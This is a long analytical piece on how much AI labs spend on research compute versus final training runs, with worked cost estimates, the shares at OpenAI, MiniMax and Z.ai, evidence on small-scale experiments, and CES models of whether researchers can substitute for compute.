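Chip-hours = 3×10^24 ÷ (9.89×10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 3.37 million

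Cost = 3.37 million × $2 ≈ $6.7 million

The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation than Epoch AI normally does.

Utilisation and price are both uncertain, so Denain and Wu run a Monte Carlo simulation with 50,000 draws. They model each as a lognormal distribution, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 15% and 35% for utilisation and $1.50 and $3.00 for price. For the example run, the simulation gives a median of about $7.8 million and a 90% interval of roughly $3.9 million to $15.8 million. The median is higher than $6.7 million because the median utilisation is about 23% rather than 25%, and the median price is $2.12.

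In each draw, Denain and Wu use the same utilisation and price for all of a company's models, because they think both depend mainly on the market and the period. Drawing separate values for each model would narrow the interval for the company's total, because high estimates for some models would often offset low estimates for others. That interval would be misleadingly narrow if the company paid a similar price for all its runs.

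Denain and Wu's article gives two different utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, and this discrepancy is the largest unresolved question about the method. The published results probably use the appendix's range, because the appendix describes the simulation. The geometric means of the two ranges are 10% and about 3%, so the choice between them changes the estimated cost of reinforcement learning about threefold.

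This discrepancy hardly matters for a model trained with little reinforcement learning. But if a tenth of the FLOP in the example went to reinforcement learning and everything else stayed the same, the whole run would cost about $7.8 million with that phase at 10% utilisation and about $11.4 million with it at 3.2%. The discrepancy will matter more for newer models if developers devote more of their training to reinforcement learning.

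### OpenAI's final runs in 2024

Epoch AI first made this kind of estimate for OpenAI. Reports in The Information and The New York Times said that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, plus $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed that the research cost was spread evenly across two years' accounts, which would mean OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. This brought the total to $6.8 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training compute from research compute, so Epoch AI counted both as R&D, for a combined $5 billion.

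Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster that trained GPT-4.5 than about the FLOP used in training, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by training time and hourly price per chip. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images and another analyst's estimate of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It assumed a run of 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Values from the middle of those ranges, about 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.12, give roughly $390 million.

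For the other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and converted it to cost using standard assumptions about utilisation and price. Its range for GPT-4o, 1×10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP, comes to about $22 million to $112 million at the utilisation and price in the worked example. Its range for the video model Sora Turbo spanned a factor of 100, from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's first reasoning models, such as o1, added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the models they were built on.

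These final runs cost roughly $500 million in total, about 10% of R&D compute spending, and GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that. The share depends on the amortization assumption. A four-year schedule would raise R&D compute spending to $7 billion and lower the share to about 7%. Treating the $1 billion as OpenAI's entire spending on research compute in 2024 would raise it to 12%.

The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. Epoch AI checked them against OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion imply a plausible margin of about 50%, and the total spending fits reports that OpenAI was losing a lot of money. The $1.8 billion presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, and including that spending would lower the research share of compute.

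The evidence that final training runs took a minority of R&D compute spending is much stronger than the evidence for the 10% figure. Even with the largest cluster, longest run and highest price in Epoch AI's ranges, training GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute.

### Matching spending to releases

A lab pays to develop a model before releasing it, so comparing one year's spending with the same year's releases would match some models to the wrong year's budget. Analyses by Epoch AI and by Denain and Wu therefore set the release window one quarter later than the spending window.

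| Company | R&D compute | Spending window | Release window | Final runs' share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | January–December 2024 | April 2024–March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024–September 2025 | January–December 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024–June 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 | 12.3% |

The one-quarter offset is a rule of thumb, and a single large model can fall on either side of the boundary. Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run probably ended in September 2024, but OpenAI didn't release the model until late February 2025. If OpenAI had waited until April, the model would have fallen outside the window, and the estimated share of final runs would have dropped from about 10% to about 2%, even though OpenAI's spending would have been the same.

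Fast growth adds to the problem. A lab whose spending quadruples each year spends about 41% more each quarter than the last. Using an offset of two quarters instead of one would therefore pair the same models with a much smaller budget and raise the estimated share.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

Until MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts, the evidence came from one company in one year. Both companies disclosed their R&D compute spending and have published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate how much of that spending went to final training runs. They estimate that these runs cost about $32 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai. By these estimates, final runs were a minority of R&D spending at both companies, even though they are in a different country from OpenAI, have different products, and had only about 3% to 4% of its R&D compute budget.

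The MiniMax result depends heavily on the training compute of one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu had to guess. Their median cost estimate is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business. Revenue share is only weak evidence of training cost, though, since a model that was cheap to train can still sell well.

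Excluding Hailuo models, final training runs would be 12.2% of MiniMax's R&D compute (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), close to the shares at OpenAI and Z.ai. Including Hailuo 02 raises the share to about 16% if its final run cost $5 million, or about 48% if it cost $51 million. The 12.2% is a lower bound because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but could not remove its experiments from the denominator.

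The published numbers for MiniMax are also not fully consistent. Denain and Wu say Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final training compute, but $18 million is more than half of the $32 million implied by the 22.6% share. Medians of skewed distributions don't generally sum to the median of the total, which may explain some of the mismatch.

The R&D totals also don't match. Denain and Wu use $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, while Epoch AI's breakdown of expenses gives $142 million for the last three of those quarters alone. The two figures can both be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on R&D compute in late 2024. If the three-quarter figure is correct, the four-quarter total should be higher, and the share spent on final runs should be lower than 22.6%.

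Z.ai's 12.3% share is probably also too high, because its disclosed R&D compute covers fees to outside providers but not the cost of equipment it owns. Including that equipment would increase the total and lower the share, though probably only modestly, since Z.ai seems to rely mostly on outside providers.

MiniMax's higher share might mean that a follower can skip some of the experiments a leader has to run. But the three companies provide little evidence either way, because Z.ai's share is so close to OpenAI's and MiniMax's depends so heavily on Hailuo 02.

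### Why a final run understates the cost of a model

If final runs take 10% of R&D compute spending, a lab spends nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar it spends on final runs. The $6.7 million run in the worked example would imply total R&D compute spending of about $30 million at the share estimated for MiniMax and about $70 million at the share estimated for OpenAI. A lab that raised only enough for the final run could not pay for the experiments needed to decide what to train.

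These multiples are averages and don't give the cost of developing a particular model. A lab's experiments serve several models at once, and some will benefit only models released years later. A failed experiment can also save money on the next model, so there is no uncontroversial way to divide the cost among releases.

Final-run costs can even move in the opposite direction from development costs. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's. New reinforcement-learning methods had made post-training, the stage after initial training on a huge body of text, much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the initial training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut initial training from $200 million to $20 million for the same performance.

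But developing those methods took a lot of testing, and OpenAI's R&D compute grew from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion over the same period. Epoch AI therefore thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, despite its smaller final run. It also suggests that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a larger model partly because the experiments would have taken too much time or compute. An analyst who tracked only final runs would have concluded that the compute needed for the best model had fallen.

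Synthetic data makes it harder to decide which compute belongs to a final training run. A lab may train a large model, use it to generate training data, and release only a smaller model trained on that data. Counting the large model's training would greatly increase the compute attributed to the smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether to count it.

### What dollars hide

Because experiments run at lower utilisation than final runs, their share of the computation can be noticeably smaller than their share of the budget. Suppose a lab spends 10% of its R&D budget on final runs at 30% utilisation and the rest on experiments at 15%. The final runs would then account for about 18% of the FLOP. Experiments would still account for most of the computation, but a lab that ran them more efficiently could do the same research for less money.

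Prices can also distort the split. The R&D total is what the lab paid, whereas the cost of its final runs is estimated from a typical market price. If OpenAI paid $1.50 per chip-hour and the analyst assumed $2.12, the estimated share of final runs would be about 40% too high, and the true share would be nearer 7% than 10%. Large customers often negotiate discounts, but labs that need capacity quickly pay more, as Anthropic did for about half of its compute in the third quarter of 2026. Dina reports that Anthropic plans to replace that capacity with cheaper long-term compute as its dedicated data centres open, so the same research could cost less in later years.

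Research and inference may also run on different chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to assign work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If researchers mostly used one kind of chip and customers another, a lab could spend the same amount on each group and still give one much more computing capacity.

R&D compute also includes much work that few people would call basic research, such as fine-tuning a model for a coding product or training an image generator or a video model like Hailuo 02. A lab that works on one scientific question can skip this work, so comparing its whole budget with a larger lab's R&D total understates its relative spending on that question. The size of the error depends on how the larger lab divides its R&D compute, which spending totals don't show.

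Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own. Anthropic estimated that from July 13 to 20, 2026, safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute and AI-driven R&D about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A single week may be unrepresentative, because a large training run can take up much of a lab's fleet for months and shrink every other share. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements, which could eventually show how much the shares vary from week to week.

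## How much compute it takes to test a research idea

Experiments take most of a lab's R&D compute, so whether a small budget is enough depends largely on how much compute each experiment takes and how many experiments the lab needs. Most ideas take little compute to try, but finding out whether a gain in a small model will hold in a large one takes a lot.

### From small runs to a confirming run

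When a lab trains small models with and without a proposed change, it usually compares their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text. If the change helps, the lab repeats the comparison on progressively larger models.

Researchers then fit a scaling law, an equation that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. The most widely used form is:

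Loss = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five values from their runs. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is because text is partly unpredictable. To test a change, a lab fits one scaling law to the runs with the change and another to the runs without it, then extends both curves to the size of the model it plans to release. If the change still looks worthwhile, the lab trains a much larger model to confirm it before starting a final training run.

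Training compute is proportional to the model's size times the amount of training data, so if the two grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of the model's size. A run with 1% of the frontier's compute therefore trains a model a tenth as large on a tenth as much data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 1,024 runs with 34 million.

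Lourie and colleagues found scaling laws in models of 4 million to 268 million parameters, although many researchers had concluded that the laws don't hold for models this small. Lourie's team traced most of the difficulty in finding them to hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before a run, such as how far each step adjusts the model. When the team tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 they found an imprecise one, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

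Small models are also harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A lab that tests an idea once, in a tiny model with default settings, may therefore reject a good one.

Lourie and colleagues used their approach to test whether a language model's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range, should come before or after its main processing steps. The field had taken nearly three years to settle this question. The team trained about 1,500 models at three sizes and found that "before" was better, which is now standard practice. By their compute ratios, the runs together equalled four or five training runs of a billion-parameter model. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, that is about 5.6×10^20 FLOP, which would cost about $1,250 at $2 per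 H100-hour and 25% utilisation. Small models use chips inefficiently, but even at a tenth of that utilisation the bill would be under $13,000.

### Where a small lab can stop

Scaling laws become unreliable when researchers extend them far beyond their data. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to several fresh samples of training runs of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near those sizes but diverged farther away because the estimates of E varied widely.

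The normalization study had the same problem. The "after" design seemed to overtake "before" at some size beyond those tested when each design had its own value of E, but "before" stayed ahead when both shared one value. Lourie and colleagues preferred "before" because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they had trained, but extrapolation alone could not have decided between the two. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) makes the general point that small models cannot show by themselves that a result will carry over to large ones, so the larger experiment is still necessary.

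Choosing between options needs less precision than forecasting a loss. *Olmix* (2026) reports a rank correlation above 0.89 between rankings of training data mixtures from models with as few as 15 million parameters and those from billion-parameter models. That is encouraging for a small lab, although a billion parameters is still far below the frontier. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) notes that methods for choosing data mixtures typically use the same hyperparameters for every mixture, which could favour a mixture only because it suits those settings.

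Reinforcement learning raises the minimum model size for a useful experiment. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reward its successes, so reinforcement learning may do little or nothing for a very small model, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) looks for a test whose results on, say, a billion-parameter model would track the reasoning performance of a 32-billion-parameter model.

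A lab can show that its idea works with a series of small, well-tuned runs of increasing size, but before it spends a year's budget on one final training run, it also needs a confirming run close to the planned scale.

### The published cost of 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, asked how much compute researchers had used to develop techniques that leading models rely on. He listed 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, including those from earlier versions of the two models. The list covers model designs, data processing, numerical shortcuts, scaling laws, training methods and ways to spread training over many chips.

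For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. The total includes ablations, which are runs that remove or replace one component to measure its effect. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the hardware, in teraFLOP per second (TFLOP/s). The table lists five of his estimates, with the cost of the same FLOP today at $2 per H100-hour and 25% utilisation.

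| Innovation | FLOP | Hardware, TFLOP/s | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the design behind most language models (2017) | 4.0×10^19 | 85 | $90 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's training memory among chips (2019) | negligible | 50,000 | – |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a Transformer (2022) | 6.2×10^20 | 2,540 | $1,400 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | 1.05×10^23 | not known | $236,000 |
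| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once (2024) | 3.85×10^23 | not known | $865,000 |

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. About half would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model (on the order of 10^21 FLOP), and about half would also have fitted under a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The caps were proposals for regulation, but a small budget limits a lab in much the same way.

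The two halves overlap only partly, however, and only about a dozen of the 36 innovations clearly fit under both caps. Nine used negligible FLOP, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and so need no long training run to check the result. These nine pass any FLOP cap, but several, such as ZeRO, needed hundreds of chips. The hardware result also rests mainly on the smaller projects. Barnett had no hardware figure for 13 innovations, and ten of those each used more than 10^22 FLOP, which would take eight H100s six weeks or more.

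Compute requirements were also rising. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the FLOP required grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval: 1.9 to 3.4), and the hardware capacity required roughly doubled each year. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of developing a typical innovation nearly doubled annually. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That much computation would cost about $2.2 million at today's prices, which a lab with $100 million a year could still afford many times over.

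### What the published figures leave out

Barnett's FLOP estimates for all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5×10^24, or $3.3 million at today's prices. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Older chips cost more per FLOP, and OpenAI works on much besides pretraining, but the gap is still more than a thousandfold. Most of the compute a frontier lab pays for therefore doesn't appear in the papers that introduce new techniques.

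Barnett counted only published experiments, so his totals leave out unpublished failures and are a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The Transformer paper credits one author with evaluating "countless model variants", far more than it reports. If only one idea in 20 works and the failures cost as much as the successes, the $3.3 million becomes $66 million, which is still modest for a well-funded lab. Nobody has good data on how many ideas fail, and Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out. He also notes that researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and give up on weak ideas sooner, so they might need less than the published projects used.

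The study leaves out reinforcement learning and other post-training methods, which matters more now than when Barnett wrote. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers was probably the largest source of progress in recent years. No comparable list exists of how much compute it took to develop those methods. Barnett could also include only innovations that developers of open models had disclosed, and developers tend to cite their own work. For example, DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for its V3 model.

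Barnett counted the paper that introduced each innovation but seldom the follow-up work that showed it still helped in bigger models. For a lab aiming at the frontier, this is probably the largest omission.

### AlexNet, the Transformer and the cost of proof

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that research doesn't need the largest computers. He said that researchers built AlexNet on two GPUs and the Transformer on 8 to 64.

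The AlexNet figure is right. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the image classifier in 2012 on two GTX 580 graphics cards in five to six days. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes training the Transformer on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100s. The base model took 12 hours and 3.3×10^18 FLOP, and the big model took three and a half days and 2.3×10^19 FLOP. The paper doesn't mention 64 GPUs, though the team may have used several machines at once. By Barnett's figures, even 64 P100s would have had a lower combined peak speed than one H100, so Sutskever's argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

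These counts measure the compute needed to invent something and get the first good evidence that it works. In 2012 and 2017 they also came close to the compute needed to show that it could beat the best existing systems, because those systems were small too. AlexNet beat its rivals in an image-recognition contest. The big Transformer beat the best published English-to-German translation systems, including one that had taken almost eight times as much compute to train. In 2017, a lab with eight GPUs could match the best machine translation systems. The Grok 4 run used about 20 million times as much compute as the big Transformer's.

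Showing that the Transformer was useful beyond that first result took far more compute than inventing it. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) describes experiments on one language pair, English to Czech, that took about four years of GPU time, or about 50 times as much as training the original big model. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) puts one automated search for a better Transformer design at the equivalent of 274,120 hours on eight P100s, compared with 84 hours for the original big model.

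Patel made this objection in the interview, saying that the Transformer became standard because people validated it "at higher and higher levels of compute". Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, with 50 different ideas, would know which was the next Transformer. Other researchers helped validate the original because its inventors had published it, but a lab that keeps its ideas secret has to validate them with its own compute.

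### Innovations whose gains grow with scale

Validation matters partly because a gain in a small model can be larger or smaller in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the most important gains varied with scale in this way. The researchers started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the algorithms responsible.

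They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it. A gain of 3× means the new method needs a third as much compute.

In their first experiments, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small Transformer at a time. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2×. They also compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, a type of network that researchers commonly used for language before 2017. All the changes together gave a gain of 7.9×, while multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7×. Improvements overlap, so a lab that tests each idea separately will overestimate their combined gain.

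They then trained three families of models with roughly 1.6 million to 29 million parameters: modern Transformers, "retro" Transformers without four later refinements, and LSTMs. In each family, the part of the loss above E fell as a power of training compute. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the later refinements gave a roughly constant gain. The LSTM improved more slowly, so the Transformer's advantage over it grew:

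Gain ∝ compute^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093) ≈ compute^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9× at one loss level and 29× at a lower one, and extrapolated to 77× at 2017 compute levels.

The other innovation whose benefit grew with scale was a change in how developers divided compute between model size and data. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues used published scaling laws to calculate the benefit of switching, without training new models. Their formula gives no gain at 10^19 FLOP, about 1.2× at 10^20, and 3.7× at 1.3×10^22, which they take as the compute of a notable model in 2023.

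At that 2023 level, they attribute a 352× gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7× to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6× to everything else they counted, which multiply to about 3,360×. The first two gains grow with scale, and together they make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, the natural measure for gains that multiply.

The totals depend heavily on uncertain assumptions. The largest models in the experiments used around 2×10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves by nearly five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. The LSTM might also have scaled better with more tuning, and nobody knows how many developers followed the 2020 advice.

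The conclusion that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is better supported, because the two innovations kept a majority of it in all these tests. That conclusion may even be too cautious, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2× gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, of 7× and 20×, which also grew with compute. However, the experiments didn't cover data quality, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may explain most of the progress that people attribute to algorithms.

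### What a lab with only small models can miss

A gain that grows with scale can still show up in small models. In models that Gundlach and colleagues trained in three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017, the Transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM. Any lab that had thought of the Transformer could have seen that it was promising, though not how much it would matter.

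A lab that tested the Chinchilla correction only at 10^19 FLOP, however, would have seen no benefit. Barnett estimates that the original study needed about 10^23 FLOP. That was a large experiment in 2022, but today it costs less than one researcher's salary at many labs.

The greatest risk is missing an idea that makes small models worse but large ones better. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the old one at 0.1% of frontier compute, and its relative efficiency grows with compute as fast as the Transformer's did. It would be about 0.95× as efficient as the old method at 1% of frontier compute, 1.8× at 10%, and 3.5× at full scale. A lab that never trained above 1% would probably drop it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but don't identify a real example. Few may be known, because researchers seldom pursue ideas that fail their first tests.

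A small test can also make an idea look better than it would at scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per model. Better data gave a 12.0× gain and better designs 3.7×. They warn that the ranking might change at scale, because a large model can use lower-quality text and because many design changes were mainly meant to keep large runs from breaking down. A test at 10^19 FLOP costs about $22, but it cannot show whether a method prevents a failure that occurs only on thousands of chips.

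A small lab can reduce both risks by looking at how a gain changes from one size to the next. An idea that goes from 0.5× to 0.95× over a tenfold increase in compute is worth testing again, while one that falls from 2× to 1.2× probably shouldn't go into the final run. The lab has to tune carefully at every size, since a badly tuned baseline can create a false trend.

### How many tests a budget buys

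Frontier scale here means 5×10^26 FLOP, the compute used for the Grok 4 run. In the table below, one test is two runs, one with the new idea and one without it, again priced at $2 per H100-hour with 25% utilisation.

| Share of frontier compute | FLOP per run | Cost per run | Tests for $100 million | Tests for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5×10^23 | $1.1 million | 44 | 445 |
| 1% | 5×10^24 | $11 million | 4 | 44 |
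| 10% | 5×10^25 | $112 million | 0 | 4 |

Even the smallest of these runs uses more compute than the published experiments behind any innovation on Barnett's list. With $100 million, a lab can explore many ideas at 0.1% of frontier scale and check a few at 1%, but it cannot afford even one comparison at 10%. If its experiments achieve half the assumed utilisation, it can run only half as many tests as the table shows. Tests at each percentage also cost more as frontier runs grow.

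A lab could combine these steps to test Patel's 50 ideas. For example, it could test all 50 at 0.1%, the best ten at 1% and the best two at 10%, with one shared baseline run at each level. That makes 51 runs for $57 million, 11 for $124 million and three for $337 million, or about $518 million in total. The lab could do extra tuning on much smaller models, where, for instance, 256 runs of 10^20 FLOP each would cost under $60,000 per idea.

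A lab with $1 billion could therefore screen 50 ideas and still have about $480 million left, less than half the cost of one frontier-scale run. A lab with $100 million could pay for the first step and three or four runs at 1%. Either lab's success would depend on whether the best idea survived the first step, which depends on how the idea's gain changes with scale and on the researchers' judgement.

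Stopping weak runs early would let a lab test more ideas on the same budget. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of 682 real training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to forecast the rest. In a pilot study, they used the forecasts to choose one run to continue from each group of related pretraining runs. The chosen runs finished close to the best results in their groups, and this method used 33.5% to 42.6% less training compute than keeping whichever runs were in the lead.

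Forecasts were less accurate for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and no method reliably identified runs that would later fail. If the pilot's savings held at larger scales, they would cut $60 million to $77 million from the first two steps of the 50-idea programme. The savings would be much smaller for the three runs at 10%, which account for about two-thirds of the cost, because by then the lab has only two ideas left and wants both runs to finish.

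## Whether talent or AI researchers can make up for less compute

A lab with little compute can save some by using judgement to stop weak runs early, but it also needs other ways to make up for having fewer chips. It can hire more researchers, hire better ones, or have AI agents do some of the work. Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another, and several researchers have recently applied it to AI labs.

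### The CES model of research

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function is:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

F is research effort, the amount of useful research a lab does in a given period. K is research compute and L is research labour. γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, a number between 0 and 1. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. ρ (rho) expresses σ on another scale.

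When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits how much research is possible. When σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to F = K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb–Douglas function.

Suppose a large lab has one unit of compute and one unit of research staff, and γ is 0.5, so its F is 1. A small lab has equally good researchers, and as many of them, but a tenth of the compute. If the inputs substitute easily, with σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and the small lab's effort is:

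F = (0.5 × 0.1^0.5 + 0.5 × 1^0.5)^2 = (0.158 + 0.5)^2 ≈ 0.43

It does 43% as much research as the large lab, and it could catch up by employing 2.8 times as many researchers. If the inputs substitute poorly, with σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1:

F = (0.5 × 0.1^−1 + 0.5 × 1^−1)^−1 = (5 + 0.5)^−1 ≈ 0.18

Hiring now barely helps. Even an infinite staff would only remove the 0.5 from the last bracket, which would raise F to 0.2.

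The result also depends on γ. If the large lab spends its money efficiently, γ in this example equals compute's share of its total spending on research compute and researchers. MiniMax spent three times as much on R&D compute as on staff in 2025, which suggests a γ of at least 0.75. With γ = 0.75 and σ = 2, the small lab's effort falls to 24%, and it needs about nine times the large lab's staff to catch up.

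Research effort is not the same as progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, connect the two with a second equation:

Rate of algorithmic improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the lab's algorithms and θ is a scaling constant. φ determines whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better. λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 0.5 and both labs started with the same algorithms, the small lab, with 43% of the large lab's effort, would improve them 66% as fast, because the large lab loses more of its effort to duplication.

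### Two opposite estimates from the same labs

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four labs: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. If labs minimise their costs, the CES function implies that:

ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

σ is therefore the slope of a line relating compute per worker to the relative price of workers.

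They estimated wages by dividing total staff costs by headcount, using DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. They filled in the other years and labs from job postings, salary websites, visa records and news reports. For compute prices, they took Epoch AI's data on GPU rental rates, matched it to the cloud provider and chips each lab probably used, and converted the rates to FLOP per dollar.

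Their figures for research compute are much weaker. They added up the training compute of each lab's notable models and assumed that research compute was always a third of that total, because The Information had reported this ratio for OpenAI's 2024 spending.

In their first specification, K is research compute, and they estimate σ at 2.58. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and compute per employee rose by an even larger factor, so the two look like strong substitutes.

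The second specification replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale are as informative as full-sized ones, x is 1,000. This time the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

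The answers differ because the price of a FLOP fell, but as training runs grew, the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs bought much more compute per employee as compute got cheaper, which looks like substitution between compute and labor. They don't seem to have cut back on frontier experiments as those got more expensive, which looks like complementarity.

But E never changes only because Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute is always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression, so its nearly perfect fit (an R² of 0.98) is weak evidence for that estimate.

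The first specification treats raw compute as the input. If that were right, adding training compute to the regression should leave σ unchanged, but σ falls sharply. Whitfill and Wu say their robustness tests give qualitatively similar results, but the first estimate drops to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, slightly on the complements side, when they calculate compute prices differently. For DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, the two estimates are 2.30 and −0.01.

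Neither number is reliable enough to use in a forecast. Whether talent or AI researchers can make up for less compute depends on how much research needs experiments near frontier scale, which varies from one idea to another. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring what they achieve. This would avoid inferring σ from a few labs' spending, but only a lab with spare compute could run the trial.

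### Davidson's case that compute binds less

Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI systems that do AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without new chips. If compute and labour are complements, even unlimited AI researchers would eventually have to wait for experiments. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this limit is looser than economic models imply.

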